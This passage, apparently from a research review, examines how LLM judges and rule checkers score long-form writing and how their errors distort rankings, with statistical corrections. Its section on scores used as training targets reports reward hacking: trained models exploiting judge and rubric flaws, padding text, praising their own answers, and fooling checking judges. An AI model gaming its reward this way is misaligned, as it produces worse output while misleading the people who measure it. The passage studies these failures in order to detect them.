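The totals vary so little partly because three of the seven tasks have scores that don't depend on the judge, and partly because differences in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o scored the news articles 9 points higher than DeepSeek-V3 did, but scored the code fixes 11 points lower.

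The table also has some arithmetic problems. The scores for the three tasks without a judge should add up to the same number in every column, but the totals imply sums of about 77.3 for four of the judges, 72.3 for Qwen2.5-72B and 81.9 for o3-mini. The Qwen2.5-72B column matches LongWeave's main results to the second decimal, so it probably covers the full test set, while the others cover 100 samples. The o3-mini total looks like a mistake. With 77.3 in place of 81.9, that total would be 29.5, and the variance of 0.45 would roughly double.

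Biography scores barely depend on the judge, which fits the high consistency on narrow criteria above, since the judge only has to find stated facts in the text. On news articles, the same model's highest score across judges is almost three times its lowest. That gap is almost as large as the one between the worst and best models in LongWeave's main results, which score 11.8 and 31.8 on that task.

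### Why the code task needs a judge at all

The code-fixing task seems to need a judge less than any other task. The model receives a Python program full of style violations and has to return a clean version that runs. The program Flake8 can count the remaining violations, and running the code shows whether it works.

The judge instead checks whether the corrected code is a "relevant and complete" response to the original code, with both shown in its prompt. This prevents a model from scoring well by returning a short, tidy program unrelated to the original, or by explaining the corrections without making them.

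But because LongWeave combines the parts of a task score with a harmonic mean, a judge that rejects almost every answer as irrelevant or incomplete can remove nearly all the credit for code that runs and follows the style rules. This probably explains the scores of 3.5 and 0.8. Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-14B may have been too strict, or they may have replied in a format the scoring program couldn't read. Xiao and colleagues don't say which, but reading a few dozen raw replies would be enough to tell.

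A script could do much of this job by checking that every function in the original still exists in the corrected version. It would ignore capitals and underscores, because some of the style rules require new names. The script would make its own mistakes, but they would not change when the judge is swapped.

### What a swap test has to show

LongWeave is meant for comparing models, and a test on one model can't show whether a comparison would hold under a new judge. Suppose one judge gives model A 31 points and model B 35, and another gives them 31 and 28. A test on model A alone would find no difference between the judges, even though they rank the two models in opposite order.

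Testing more models would be especially useful here because LongWeave's default judge, Qwen2.5-72B, may favour Qwen models. About half the models in the main results are Qwen models, and Qwen2.5-72B has the highest news score of all, 31.8, when judging its own outputs. It may simply be good at following a style guide, but swapping judges on a Llama model's outputs can't rule out favouritism.

*RubricAtlas* has a much better design, in which two judges independently marked the same 989 reports by ten research agents. They gave the same verdict on 85.4% of 81,469 checkpoints (kappa 0.71). The second judge was stricter and scored reports 8.0 points lower on average. But the two rankings of the agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.87, so about three of the 45 pairs of agents changed places. None of the 28 pairs that the first judge had separated by more than 2 points changed places.

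That last figure is more useful than the correlation because readers can use it to judge which gaps to believe. A correlation also tends to be higher when the tested systems differ a lot in ability.

*ARE-bench* (2026) swapped judges on seven research agents and found rank correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. With seven systems, 0.96 corresponds to one pair of neighbours changing places and 0.93 to two pairs. In *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants offer useful help beyond the request, three judges agreed only moderately on single labels (kappa 0.35 to 0.46) but better on the ranking of models (0.64 to 0.89). Disagreements on single items partly average out in a ranking, so a swap test should report agreement on both items and rankings.

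Breaking results down by task or dimension shows where the choice of judge affects scores. *Super Research* (2026) had three judges score 120 long reports. Scores varied between judges by 7.8% of the scale when the judges rated objectivity directly, but by only 1.1% when they just extracted information for a calculation based on a graph of verified facts. The second method leaves less to the judge's opinion, but its consistency doesn't prove that the calculation measures objectivity.

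A sound test of swapping judges keeps the texts fixed, covers several models of similar strength from different developers, and reports both rank agreement and scores by task. It also runs each judge at least twice, because otherwise ordinary noise will look like a difference between judges. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, has a suitable design for the repeats. Its two judges, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each grade 52 submissions four times, and it counts unanimous verdicts separately for the overall grade, the pass decisions and every rubric item.

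### Panels that share their mistakes

Some benchmarks use several judges at once and average their scores or take a vote. The short-story benchmark that Epoch AI describes had a panel of seven. A panel reduces the influence of any one judge's quirks, but it can't remove mistakes that its members share.

The usual way to express this is the effective number of judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

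Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, from 0 if they err independently to 1 if they always err together. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones. Adding more judges can't raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 5 in this case.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation between the errors of nine judge models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the correct answer was the majority vote of 100 people. The correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

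The nine-judge panel's vote was right 72.0% of the time, while a panel of independent judges of the same quality was predicted to reach about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But the nine judges averaged only 67.5%, and nobody knows which one is best without human labels. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for someone without labels, though testing the judges and keeping one may work better when labels are available.

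Agreement within a panel is still informative. Kohli's nine judges were right 90.9% of the time when they were unanimous, and the majority was right about 63% of the time on the remaining items. A split vote is therefore a good reason to send an item to a human reader, although a unanimous vote is weaker evidence than it appears.

Stronger judges may share even more of their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers with known preferences. The three averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time. Adding three Gemini models and five small open models raised the effective number of judges to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy to 91.5%, because the weaker judges'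 errors were more independent but also more frequent. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate than the original three (71.3% against 68.0%).

Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. If a label is wrong, every judge that gets the item right is marked wrong. Accurate judges make few other errors, so these make up a larger share of their total. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language-model judges repeated the high-confidence errors of another type of automatic judge in 218 of 252 possible cases, when about 121 were expected. One explanation the paper considers is that the criterion's wording pointed clearly to one answer while the human label gave another. Reading the items that every judge gets wrong is therefore an easy way to find faults in a rubric.

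Shared errors also distort significance tests. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of texts produce 1,000 votes, but votes on the same pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues compared a test that treats every vote as independent with one that treats each pair as a single observation. In the category with the largest effect, 28% of simulated comparisons were significant only when votes were treated as independent. For mathematics and precise instruction-following, the share was at most 2%.

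These panels judged short texts, so the correlations may differ for reports of 10,000 words. If the seven judges of the short-story benchmark were as correlated as Kohli's nine, they gave about as much information as two independent judges. A benchmark with a fixed budget for long texts would then usually gain more from extra requests than from a fourth or fifth judge.

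## Scores used as training targets

The tests so far mostly measured how well a scorer grades a given set of texts. When developers use the same scorer as a reward, training works as a search for texts that it overrates. A scoring error that rarely affects ordinary texts can then affect nearly everything the trained model writes.

### How training finds a scorer's errors

Most of the studies below use a training method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one request, and the scorer gives each answer a reward r. The method then calculates each answer's advantage:

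advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. It uses only the reward, so a false pass counts as much as a true one.

Suppose a judge model checks whether reports on a flood barrier are neutral, and wrongly passes any that open by promising a balanced account. If one ordinary report in 200 opens this way, an audit of 100 reports will probably contain no example. But if the model being trained writes 16 drafts per request, about 8% of the groups of drafts will include one. When the other drafts in such a group fail, training makes that opening more common.

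Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and separate random errors from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In theory, random errors only slow learning, by a factor of:

J = 1 − false pass rate − false fail rate

Youden's J is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a model trained on a scorer with 80% balanced accuracy would learn at 60% of the speed possible with a perfect scorer. One reviewed study reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and the trained model still scored 72%, compared with 76% without the errors. In another study, on arithmetic, the checker also accepted any answer containing a certain word, and the model's accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model did not learn to use it. Balanced accuracy measured before training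 is therefore a poor guide to the outcome unless the errors are known to be random.

### Constraint checkers as rewards

Checkers make convenient rewards because they are deterministic and take little compute. IFEval's 25 constraint types are public, so developers can train on them directly. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test whether skill at following these constraints carries over to others. It has 300 prompts and 58 new constraint types, such as keeping a ratio of two statements to one question.

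In mid-2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. The gap alone can't prove this, because they looked for challenging constraints for IFBench, and these may be harder than IFEval's. Their experiment with number ranges is better evidence. They trained a model on IFEval's own constraint types but with different values, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences when the test used 1 to 20. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test's range, so part of what models learn from such training depends on the particular values used.

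They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model with rewards from the checkers, using IFEval's constraints and 29 others that don't appear in IFBench. The last column shows the AlpacaEval win rate, used here as a measure of general quality.

| Tülu 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker reward | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker and quality reward | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

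The IFBench score rose by 19 points on constraints the model had never practised, so the model learned more than how to meet the constraints on IFEval's list. But the AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third, which the paper describes as slight harm. In one of its examples, the prompt was a maths problem about the price of flowers that also demanded at least 972 words, certain keywords and highlighted passages. The output kept repeating the highlighted keywords and did not solve the problem.

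In another check, GPT-4.1 rated answers to IFEval and IFBench prompts with the constraints removed, and it preferred the answers from before training. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since a text that follows an odd constraint will look odd to a judge that isn't shown the constraint. The AlpacaEval result is more convincing because its instructions are ordinary requests.

The last row of the table shows an attempt to fix this. If an answer earned any checker reward, a second model rated its general quality. A rating above 7, about the average, added 1 to the reward, and a lower rating subtracted 0.5. This recovered most of the AlpacaEval loss but kept only about a quarter of the IFBench gain. The run also used smaller groups of answers and may have been shorter, so the quality reward may not explain the whole difference.

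*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also combines code with a model, but divides the constraints between the two. Code checks length, format and keywords, and the reasoning model QwQ-32B checks everything else, such as style. Each gives a score of 1 if the answer meets all the constraints it checks and 0 otherwise, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

They first tested this division on pairs of answers where one followed the instructions better. This test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the other benchmark of that name. Code alone picked the better answer in 48.6% of cases, QwQ-32B alone in 37.4%, and the combination in 58.1%. These figures are low for a choice between two answers, presumably because a tie counts as an error. Training with the combined reward raised an earlier version of the Tülu model from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval and from 7.9 to 22.0 on AlpacaEval.

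Different starting points may explain why that rise looks like the opposite of what Pyatkin and colleagues found. Their model had already learned from pairs of better and worse answers, so it had general quality to lose. The model in *VERIF* had not had that training. For comparison, the fully trained Tülu 3 scored 39.9 on the same test. A second model's AlpacaEval score barely changed, from 16.6 to 15.5. The division of labour therefore seems not to harm general quality, but a direct comparison with Pyatkin and colleagues' result would have to start from the same model.

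### Training a model to hit a length

*LARFT* describes a way to train models with VOLTBench's length formula as the reward. The training data has 8,732 requests with targets from 10 to 4,000 words. The model writes four answers to each request, and the method discards answers that get stuck in repetition, which could otherwise earn a good reward.

The method also uses the failed attempts. It shows the model its own text and trains it to give the same word count as a program. This second task has the most weight at the start of training and none by the end. Training only on counting hardly changed how well models hit a target length, so recognising a length and producing it seem to be separate skills. Counting did help when combined with the length reward.

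The table shows scores on LongBench-Write for targets of up to 4,000 words.

| Model | Length: before | Length reward only | With counting | Quality: before | Length reward only | With counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.4 | 87.2 | 88.3 | 68.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.9 | 93.8 | 96.8 | 78.6 | 75.7 | 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 88.3 | 88.7 | 48.9 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8 | 90.4 | 94.8 | 62.9 | 58.9 | 62.4 |

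Training on the length reward alone lowered quality for three of the four models, by up to 4 points. With counting added, quality rose for three and stayed about the same for the fourth. So length training doesn't have to make texts worse, at least according to a judge model prompted to disregard length. It can still weaken other abilities. The paper gives 2 points as the largest drop on three general tests, but its results show Llama-3.1-8B losing 8 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

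### Forcing a model to keep writing

A model can also reach a target length without being trained to do so. A language model scores every possible next token, and the program normally picks among those with high scores. One possible token marks the end of the text. The decoding method in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, which produced the 15,651-word novel discussed earlier, prevents the program from picking that token until the model has reached the last section. It blocks stock closing phrases in the same way.

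The program also controls when each section ends. Once a section reaches its target length, the program waits for the end of a sentence or paragraph and then strongly raises the score of the next section's title. If neither comes within a set margin, for example 100 tokens, it raises the title's score anyway.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B reached 78% mean length accuracy on the 100-chapter novel, compared with 32% for LongWriter-8B, a model trained for long writing. The abstract gives 148% as the increase in the base model's output length, but that figure is the difference from LongWriter-8B. The gain over Qwen2.5-7B was the 35-fold one mentioned earlier.

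The 78% is almost no evidence of writing ability, because the model had no way to stop. The same procedure would push a model that wrote nonsense towards the same length. On the paper's code-writing task, the forced model got 100% of the required sections right, but Qwen2.5-7B had already scored 99.8% without the method. The method therefore explains little of the gap between the forced model and LongWriter-8B, which scored 32.6%.

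The experiment does show that models sometimes stop early even when they could write more. The longer stories contained less repetition than the baseline models' stories. The paper also reports a small double-blind test in which people's ratings of fluency, coherence and how well the stories followed the instructions agreed with the automatic results. A stricter test would apply the same forcing to LongWriter-8B and ask readers to compare chapter 80 of each novel.

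### Three rewards at once

A single reward leaves a model free to neglect everything else, so the developers of *LongWriter-Zero* combined three.

The length reward starts with QwQ-32B, which predicts a suitable range of words for each request. If L is the length of the text, the reward is:

- below the range: L / lower limit
- within the range: 1
- above the range: (maximum − L) / (maximum − upper limit)

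The prompt for QwQ-32B turns "no more than 2,000 words" into a range of 1,800 to 2,000. A 900-word answer would therefore earn 0.5, while LIFEBench's formula would give it full marks. The lower bound stops a very short answer from earning full marks just by staying under the maximum, but it also penalises a writer who needs only 900 words.

The writing reward comes from a model trained on people's choices between two texts. The format reward checks that the output has one planning section followed by one answer, and it deducts points for repeated content. Without that deduction, a model could reach the target length by writing nearly identical paragraphs.

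The three rewards use different scales, so simply averaging them would give the one with the largest numbers the most influence. *LongWriter-Zero* instead converts each reward to an advantage within the group and averages those:

final advantage = (length advantage + writing advantage + format advantage) / 3

Scaling each reward by its spread within a group of drafts keeps the rewards balanced, but it can also magnify small differences. In a group of two drafts, length rewards of 0.99 and 1.00 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.20 and 1.00. Once the model has learned to hit its length targets, trivial differences in length can count as much as real differences in writing.

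The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 8.69 on WritingBench, just ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B at 8.68. On Arena-Write it was rated 1,447, compared with 1,343 for the next best models. The Arena-Write result is not fully independent, because the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, is also the base of the model that provides the writing reward.

The paper reports that during training the model fell into formulaic openings that the writing reward scored highly. It also added reworded repeats of earlier passages to reach the target length, which the repetition check often missed, and inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that added no meaning. Stronger checks reduced these problems but did not remove them. None of the rewards tests facts in any detail.

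A ghost story in the paper's case studies contradicts itself, although the request asked for clear logic. The narrator remembers being rocked to sleep by their mother as a child, then explains that she died giving birth to them. One story can't show how common such errors are, but no part of the reward specifically checks for them.

### Fooling the judge and satisfying the rubric

The clearest failure in creative writing comes from *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025), in which Qwen3-32B-Base was trained with a reward model that gives each text a single number. The trained model's answers began to turn into gibberish, and many were nearly unreadable. It still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, the highest of any model in the paper, even though the WritingBench judge was not used in training. The team's own scorer, which had agreed well with human ratings, gave it 2.83, compared with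 3.84 for a model trained by a different method.

Comments on its own merits made up 22% of the average answer from the first model and 4% from the second. The second model was trained with a judge that writes a critique of two answers before scoring them. On a test of creative-writing preferences, this judge was less accurate than the single-number reward model (57.5% against 64.7%), yet training with it gave better results. The more accurate scorer was therefore not the safer training target, although the training algorithms also differed and may explain part of the improvement.

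In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how such errors build up. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer medical and science questions, using a judge model's marks on rubric criteria as the reward. Every 25 steps, they examined the criteria that the judge had started to pass and counted a pass as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

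| Training judge | Subject | False passes before training, share of all criteria | Wrong share of new passes during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The two percentage columns have different denominators, and borderline criteria probably switch between fail and pass more often than clear ones, so the rise is more informative than the level. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, most of the apparent progress late in training was wrong by the panel's standard. On the separate HealthBench test, the medical model peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

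Both judges passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer only implied, and accepted a related topic in place of the required point. Peng and colleagues also found the first mistake in research reports written without such training, so training seems to amplify existing weaknesses more than it creates new ones.

A better judge fixed only part of the problem. When the panel of three judges used the rubric, it preferred the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the original model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 higher than the original on completeness, but 0.85 lower on factual correctness, 1.10 lower on relevance and 2.91 lower on conciseness.

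The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to checking correctness or avoiding faults. Judges are best at checking for required content, so criteria of this kind work well for grading finished reports. But using them as a training signal rewards a model for adding more material. Mahmoud and colleagues found that answers became longer and made more false claims during training, though they did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would prevent this.

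### Noticing the problem in time

The training judge's score usually keeps rising, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes grading the same answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A growing gap between their scores suggests that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

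Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers while it could see the rubric, then calculated how likely the same model was to produce those answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end of the run or close to it.

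A second judge used to check the results can also be fooled. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models trained with reasoning judges fooled the stronger judge used for checking and reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing test. *Writing-RL* (2025) sensibly used Qwen-Plus as the judge in training and other judges for testing. But one of its three tests was WritingBench, and its starting models had already been trained on WritingBench's training set, so changing the judge didn't make that test independent.

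*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a judge and trains a model against it. Gupta and Joshi report that models exploited six of the eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 training steps, and never exploited the other two. A short training run may therefore end before the model starts to exploit a weakness.

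### When people prefer the trained model

Human readers have also confirmed some gains. Jia and colleagues used their critique-writing judge to further train a model that had already learned from example texts, and had people compare the results on 166 requests. The trained model's text was better in 47 cases, worse in 13 and about the same in 106, which is a clear preference even though most requests showed little difference. The same model's WritingBench score rose only slightly, from 8.56 to 8.68.

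The human raters also compared the critique-trained version with one trained on the single-number reward. They preferred the critique-trained text in 28 cases and the other in 18, a difference that could be due to chance. On WritingBench, the single-number version scored higher, at 8.77. Starting from a model that could already write well seems to have prevented the collapse into gibberish that the same reward caused in the base model.

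Three annotators compared texts from *LongWriter-Zero* with texts from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, and on balance preferred *LongWriter-Zero*. They called more ties than the judge model GPT-4.1 did, which slightly lowered *LongWriter-Zero*'s win rate. Before reward training, *LongWriter-Zero* was also trained further on books and reports, and the annotators saw no texts from that stage. Their preference shows that a model trained on these scores can write well, but not how much the rewards contributed.

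## How scoring errors change results and rankings

Error rates describe single verdicts, but benchmark pass rates and rankings combine thousands of them. A scorer that makes the same errors on every model's texts mostly moves the scores closer together. If its errors differ from model to model, the ranking can reverse, and collecting more automatic verdicts won't correct this.

### From the true pass rate to the observed one

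Let θ be the share of texts that really meet a requirement, a the share of true passes that the scorer recognises, and b the share of true fails that it recognises. The observed pass rate p includes the good texts it correctly passes and the bad texts it wrongly passes:

p = θ × a + (1 − θ) × (1 − b)

Suppose a is 95% and b is 90%, close to what Peng and colleagues measured for leading judges on single criteria. A model with a true pass rate of 60% then appears to have 57% + 4% = 61%, and one with 80% appears to have 76% + 2% = 78%. The formula multiplies every true gap by Youden's J from the last section, a + b − 1, which is 0.85 here, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 17. The order holds as long as J is positive and the same for both models.

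*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel out at one true rate, which is two-thirds in this example. The observed rate is too high for models below that point and too low for models above it.

### When the errors differ between models

Suppose model A has a true pass rate of 75% and model B has 80%. With the error rates above, their observed rates would be 74% and 78%. But suppose A writes in a confident, heavily formatted style that the judge tends to favour, so the judge passes 30% of A's bad texts instead of 10%. A's observed rate then rises to 79%, above B's 78%, although the judge still scores 89% of A's texts correctly.

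Scoring errors are most likely to reverse the ranking of models with similar scores. Large gaps are harder to reverse. For the 60% model to overtake the 80% model, the judge would have to pass more than half of the 60% model's bad texts. Scoring more texts narrows the error range around the wrong difference but does not correct it.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much larger reversal in real data. Two judges marked two models' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind and the other's put it 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma 3's answers (J of 0.09 and 0.18) than Qwen's (0.38 and 0.53). One of the judges was Gemma 4 31B, so bias toward its own model family can't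 explain the result. This is an extreme case, since a J of 0.09 is barely better than guessing.

Even a small bias can produce a false finding. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) used 860 real essays on four topics, each scored from 1 to 5 by trained raters. The average human scores for the topics were almost equal, between 3.06 and 3.15. A panel of six judge models scored essays on one topic 0.15 points too high and those on another 0.06 too low. A standard test on the panel's scores therefore found a highly significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), while testing the human scores for the same difference gave p = 0.47. The panel had passed the usual check, with a kappa of 0.66 against human ratings of a random sample.

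Higher agreement does not necessarily reduce false findings. In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small constant bias becomes statistically detectable when a judge's scores have little random noise. For yes-or-no verdicts, higher kappa reduced the risk, but one setting with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time, when the test should have allowed 5%.

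### Inverting the formula

If the error rates are known, solving the first formula for θ recovers the true rate:

θ = (p + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

An observed 61% becomes (0.61 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85 = 60%, and 78% becomes 80%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee and colleagues apply it to judge models and add an error range that includes the uncertainty in a and b, which have to be estimated from texts that humans have labelled. Apart from small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

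[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × b(1 − b)/m₀ + θ² × a(1 − a)/m₁] / (a + b − 1)²

Here n is the number of automatic verdicts, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good texts with human labels. With 1,000 verdicts and 200 labelled texts, 80 of them bad, the corrected 60% has a 95% error range of about ±5.5 points. Treating the verdicts as exact would give the raw 61% a misleadingly narrow range of ±3.0. Even with unlimited automatic verdicts, the corrected range would only shrink to ±4.1, because the uncertainty from having only 200 labels would remain.

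The correction magnifies errors when the judge is weak, because it divides by J. If a judge recognises only 60% of true passes and 60% of true fails, J is 0.2, and an error of 2 percentage points in the observed pass rate becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected rate. The correction can also return impossible values. With the original error rates, an observed pass rate of 5% becomes −6%, which Lee and colleagues would replace with zero.

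Human labels alone sometimes give a more precise estimate than a judge's scores corrected with those labels. If a judge is equally good at recognising passes and fails, Lee and colleagues' formula implies that it must get at least 85.4% of each right before the corrected estimate can have a smaller variance than the human labels alone. A judge at 94.7%, the best balanced accuracy on research-report criteria, would achieve a smaller variance for true pass rates between about 7% and 93%. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on human preferences from Chatbot Arena achieved this.

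Estimating a and b once and using them for every model saves labels, but the correction then stretches all the scores in the same way and can never change their order. In the invented example above, using the error rates measured on B for both models turns A's 79% into 81% and B's 78% into 80%, so A still leads. If the ranking is wrong because the scorer's error rates differ between models, only separate labels for each model can reveal it.

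### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

Prediction-powered inference doesn't need the two error rates. Experts label a random sample of the texts, and the average difference between their scores and the judge's scores on that sample corrects the judge's average on the full set:

estimate = judge's average on all other texts + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled texts

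Suppose a judge passes 61% of 1,900 unlabelled reports. On another 100 reports, drawn at random from the same set, experts pass 62 and the judge passes 64. The judge's pass rate is 2 points higher than the experts' on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 61% − 2 points = 59%. If the judge has the error rates used above, the error range is about ±5.6 points, compared with ±9.6 from the experts' 100 labels alone. The judge's verdicts alone would give a range of about ±2 points, but around a pass rate that may be wrong.

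A newer version multiplies the judge's scores by a weight, which is close to zero for a useless judge and close to one for an accurate one. According to Arawjo, the number of human labels that the combined estimate is worth is:

effective labels = m / (1 − ρ² × (1 − m/N))

Here m is the number of human labels, N is the total number of texts, and ρ is the correlation between human and judge scores. The example judge has a ρ² of about 0.73, so using it with human labels for 100 of 2,000 texts gives about the same precision as 325 human labels alone. Arawjo recommends aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and dropping the judge if ρ² is below 0.2.

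The saving is much larger for narrow questions than for preferences. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If wins are evenly split and there are no ties, that agreement rate gives a ρ² of about 0.13. Under the same assumptions, a judge that scores 94.7% of individual criteria correctly has a ρ² of 0.80.

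For comparing two models, the relevant correlation is between the automatic and human measurements of the difference in their scores on the same request. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, show that the square of this correlation is roughly the share of human labels saved, provided there are many more automatic scores than labels. A judge model may easily separate good reports from terrible ones but still be little help in deciding which of two good models wrote the better report.

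On the essays, this kind of correction removed the false finding (p = 0.31). Arawjo then repeated the analysis with 300 random samples of 30 labelled essays per topic. The corrected analysis produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of the samples, the same share as an analysis of the human scores alone.

Prediction-powered inference depends on random sampling. Suppose the 100 labels come from an older, easier batch of reports with a true pass rate of 80%. The judge's pass rate on that batch is 2 points too low, so the correction would raise the judge's 61% on the new reports to 63%, when the true rate is 60%. Inverting the formula would still give the right answer, as long as the judge's two error rates hadn't changed. Inversion is therefore better suited to old labels, and prediction-powered inference to a fresh random sample from each model.

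Adjusting the judge's prompt on the labelled texts also invalidates the method, because the judge will make fewer errors on those texts than on the rest. Very small samples are risky too, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 labels for each model or condition. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most versions of the method assume that earlier results don't influence which texts or pairs of models people compare next, so a leaderboard that picks the next pair based on previous votes needs a different version.

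Fiedler's biology results show how the corrections perform with a very weak judge. The figures are Gemma 3's estimated lead over Qwen 2.5 in points, with 95% error ranges in brackets. The true lead was 4.8 points.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Inversion, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
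| Inversion, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

Using the same error rates across models made the wrong answer worse. Estimating them separately for each model gave an error range too wide to be useful. Prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead but overstated its lead, and one of its two error ranges did not include the true value. Fiedler recommends publishing J for each model and the difference in J between models, both with error ranges. If J is low or clearly differs between models, authors should weaken their claims instead of picking the correction that gives the most convenient result. Arawjo's checklist adds the judge's exact version and prompt, how texts were chosen for human labelling, and the effective number of labels.

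For rubric-based scores, it makes sense to sample whole reports. Forty criteria marked on one report are all affected by its style and faults, and so provide much less information than 40 criteria marked on 40 reports.

### Many small errors in one score

Small errors add up quickly in prompt-level accuracy, because one failed check is enough to fail a text. Suppose there are 20 checks, each with an independent 2% chance of failing a good text. A model that wrote only perfect texts would then score about 67% (0.98²⁰), and readers could mistake the other 33 points for room to improve.

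| False fails per check | 5 checks | 20 checks | 40 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 45% |
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 13% |

The table gives the share of perfect texts that pass every check, and shows how a small bias grows with the number of checks. If a checker wrongly fails 1% of requirements for one model and 3% for another, perhaps because the second uses bold text for its headings, two models that meet every requirement would score 82% and 54% on texts with 20 checks. If the benchmark instead reported the average share of requirements met, they would score 99% and 97%.

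False passes have less effect on an all-or-nothing score. If each check misses 10% of violations, a text with one fault still passes about 7% of the time, while a text with three faults almost never passes.

Real errors are seldom independent. If 20 checks have an average error rate of 2% and always fail together, for example because the program can't find the sections, only 2% of perfect texts fail. If one check wrongly fails 40% of perfect texts and the other 19 make no errors, the average is still 2%, but 40% of perfect texts fail. The average error rate therefore isn't enough to predict how many perfect texts will fail, and repairing one bad check can help more than improving all the others.

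### Rules for combining scores

Benchmark designers also have to decide how much a good score in one area can make up for a bad one in another. On LongBench-Write requests for 4,000 to 20,000 words, GPT-4o scored 5.6 for length and 85.3 for quality. Bai and colleagues use the ordinary mean of the two scores, which gives 45. The harmonic mean, which Xiao and colleagues use, would give 10.5.

The table adds two invented results and GPT-4o's scores when it planned the text and wrote it in sections.

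| Result | Length | Quality | Mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
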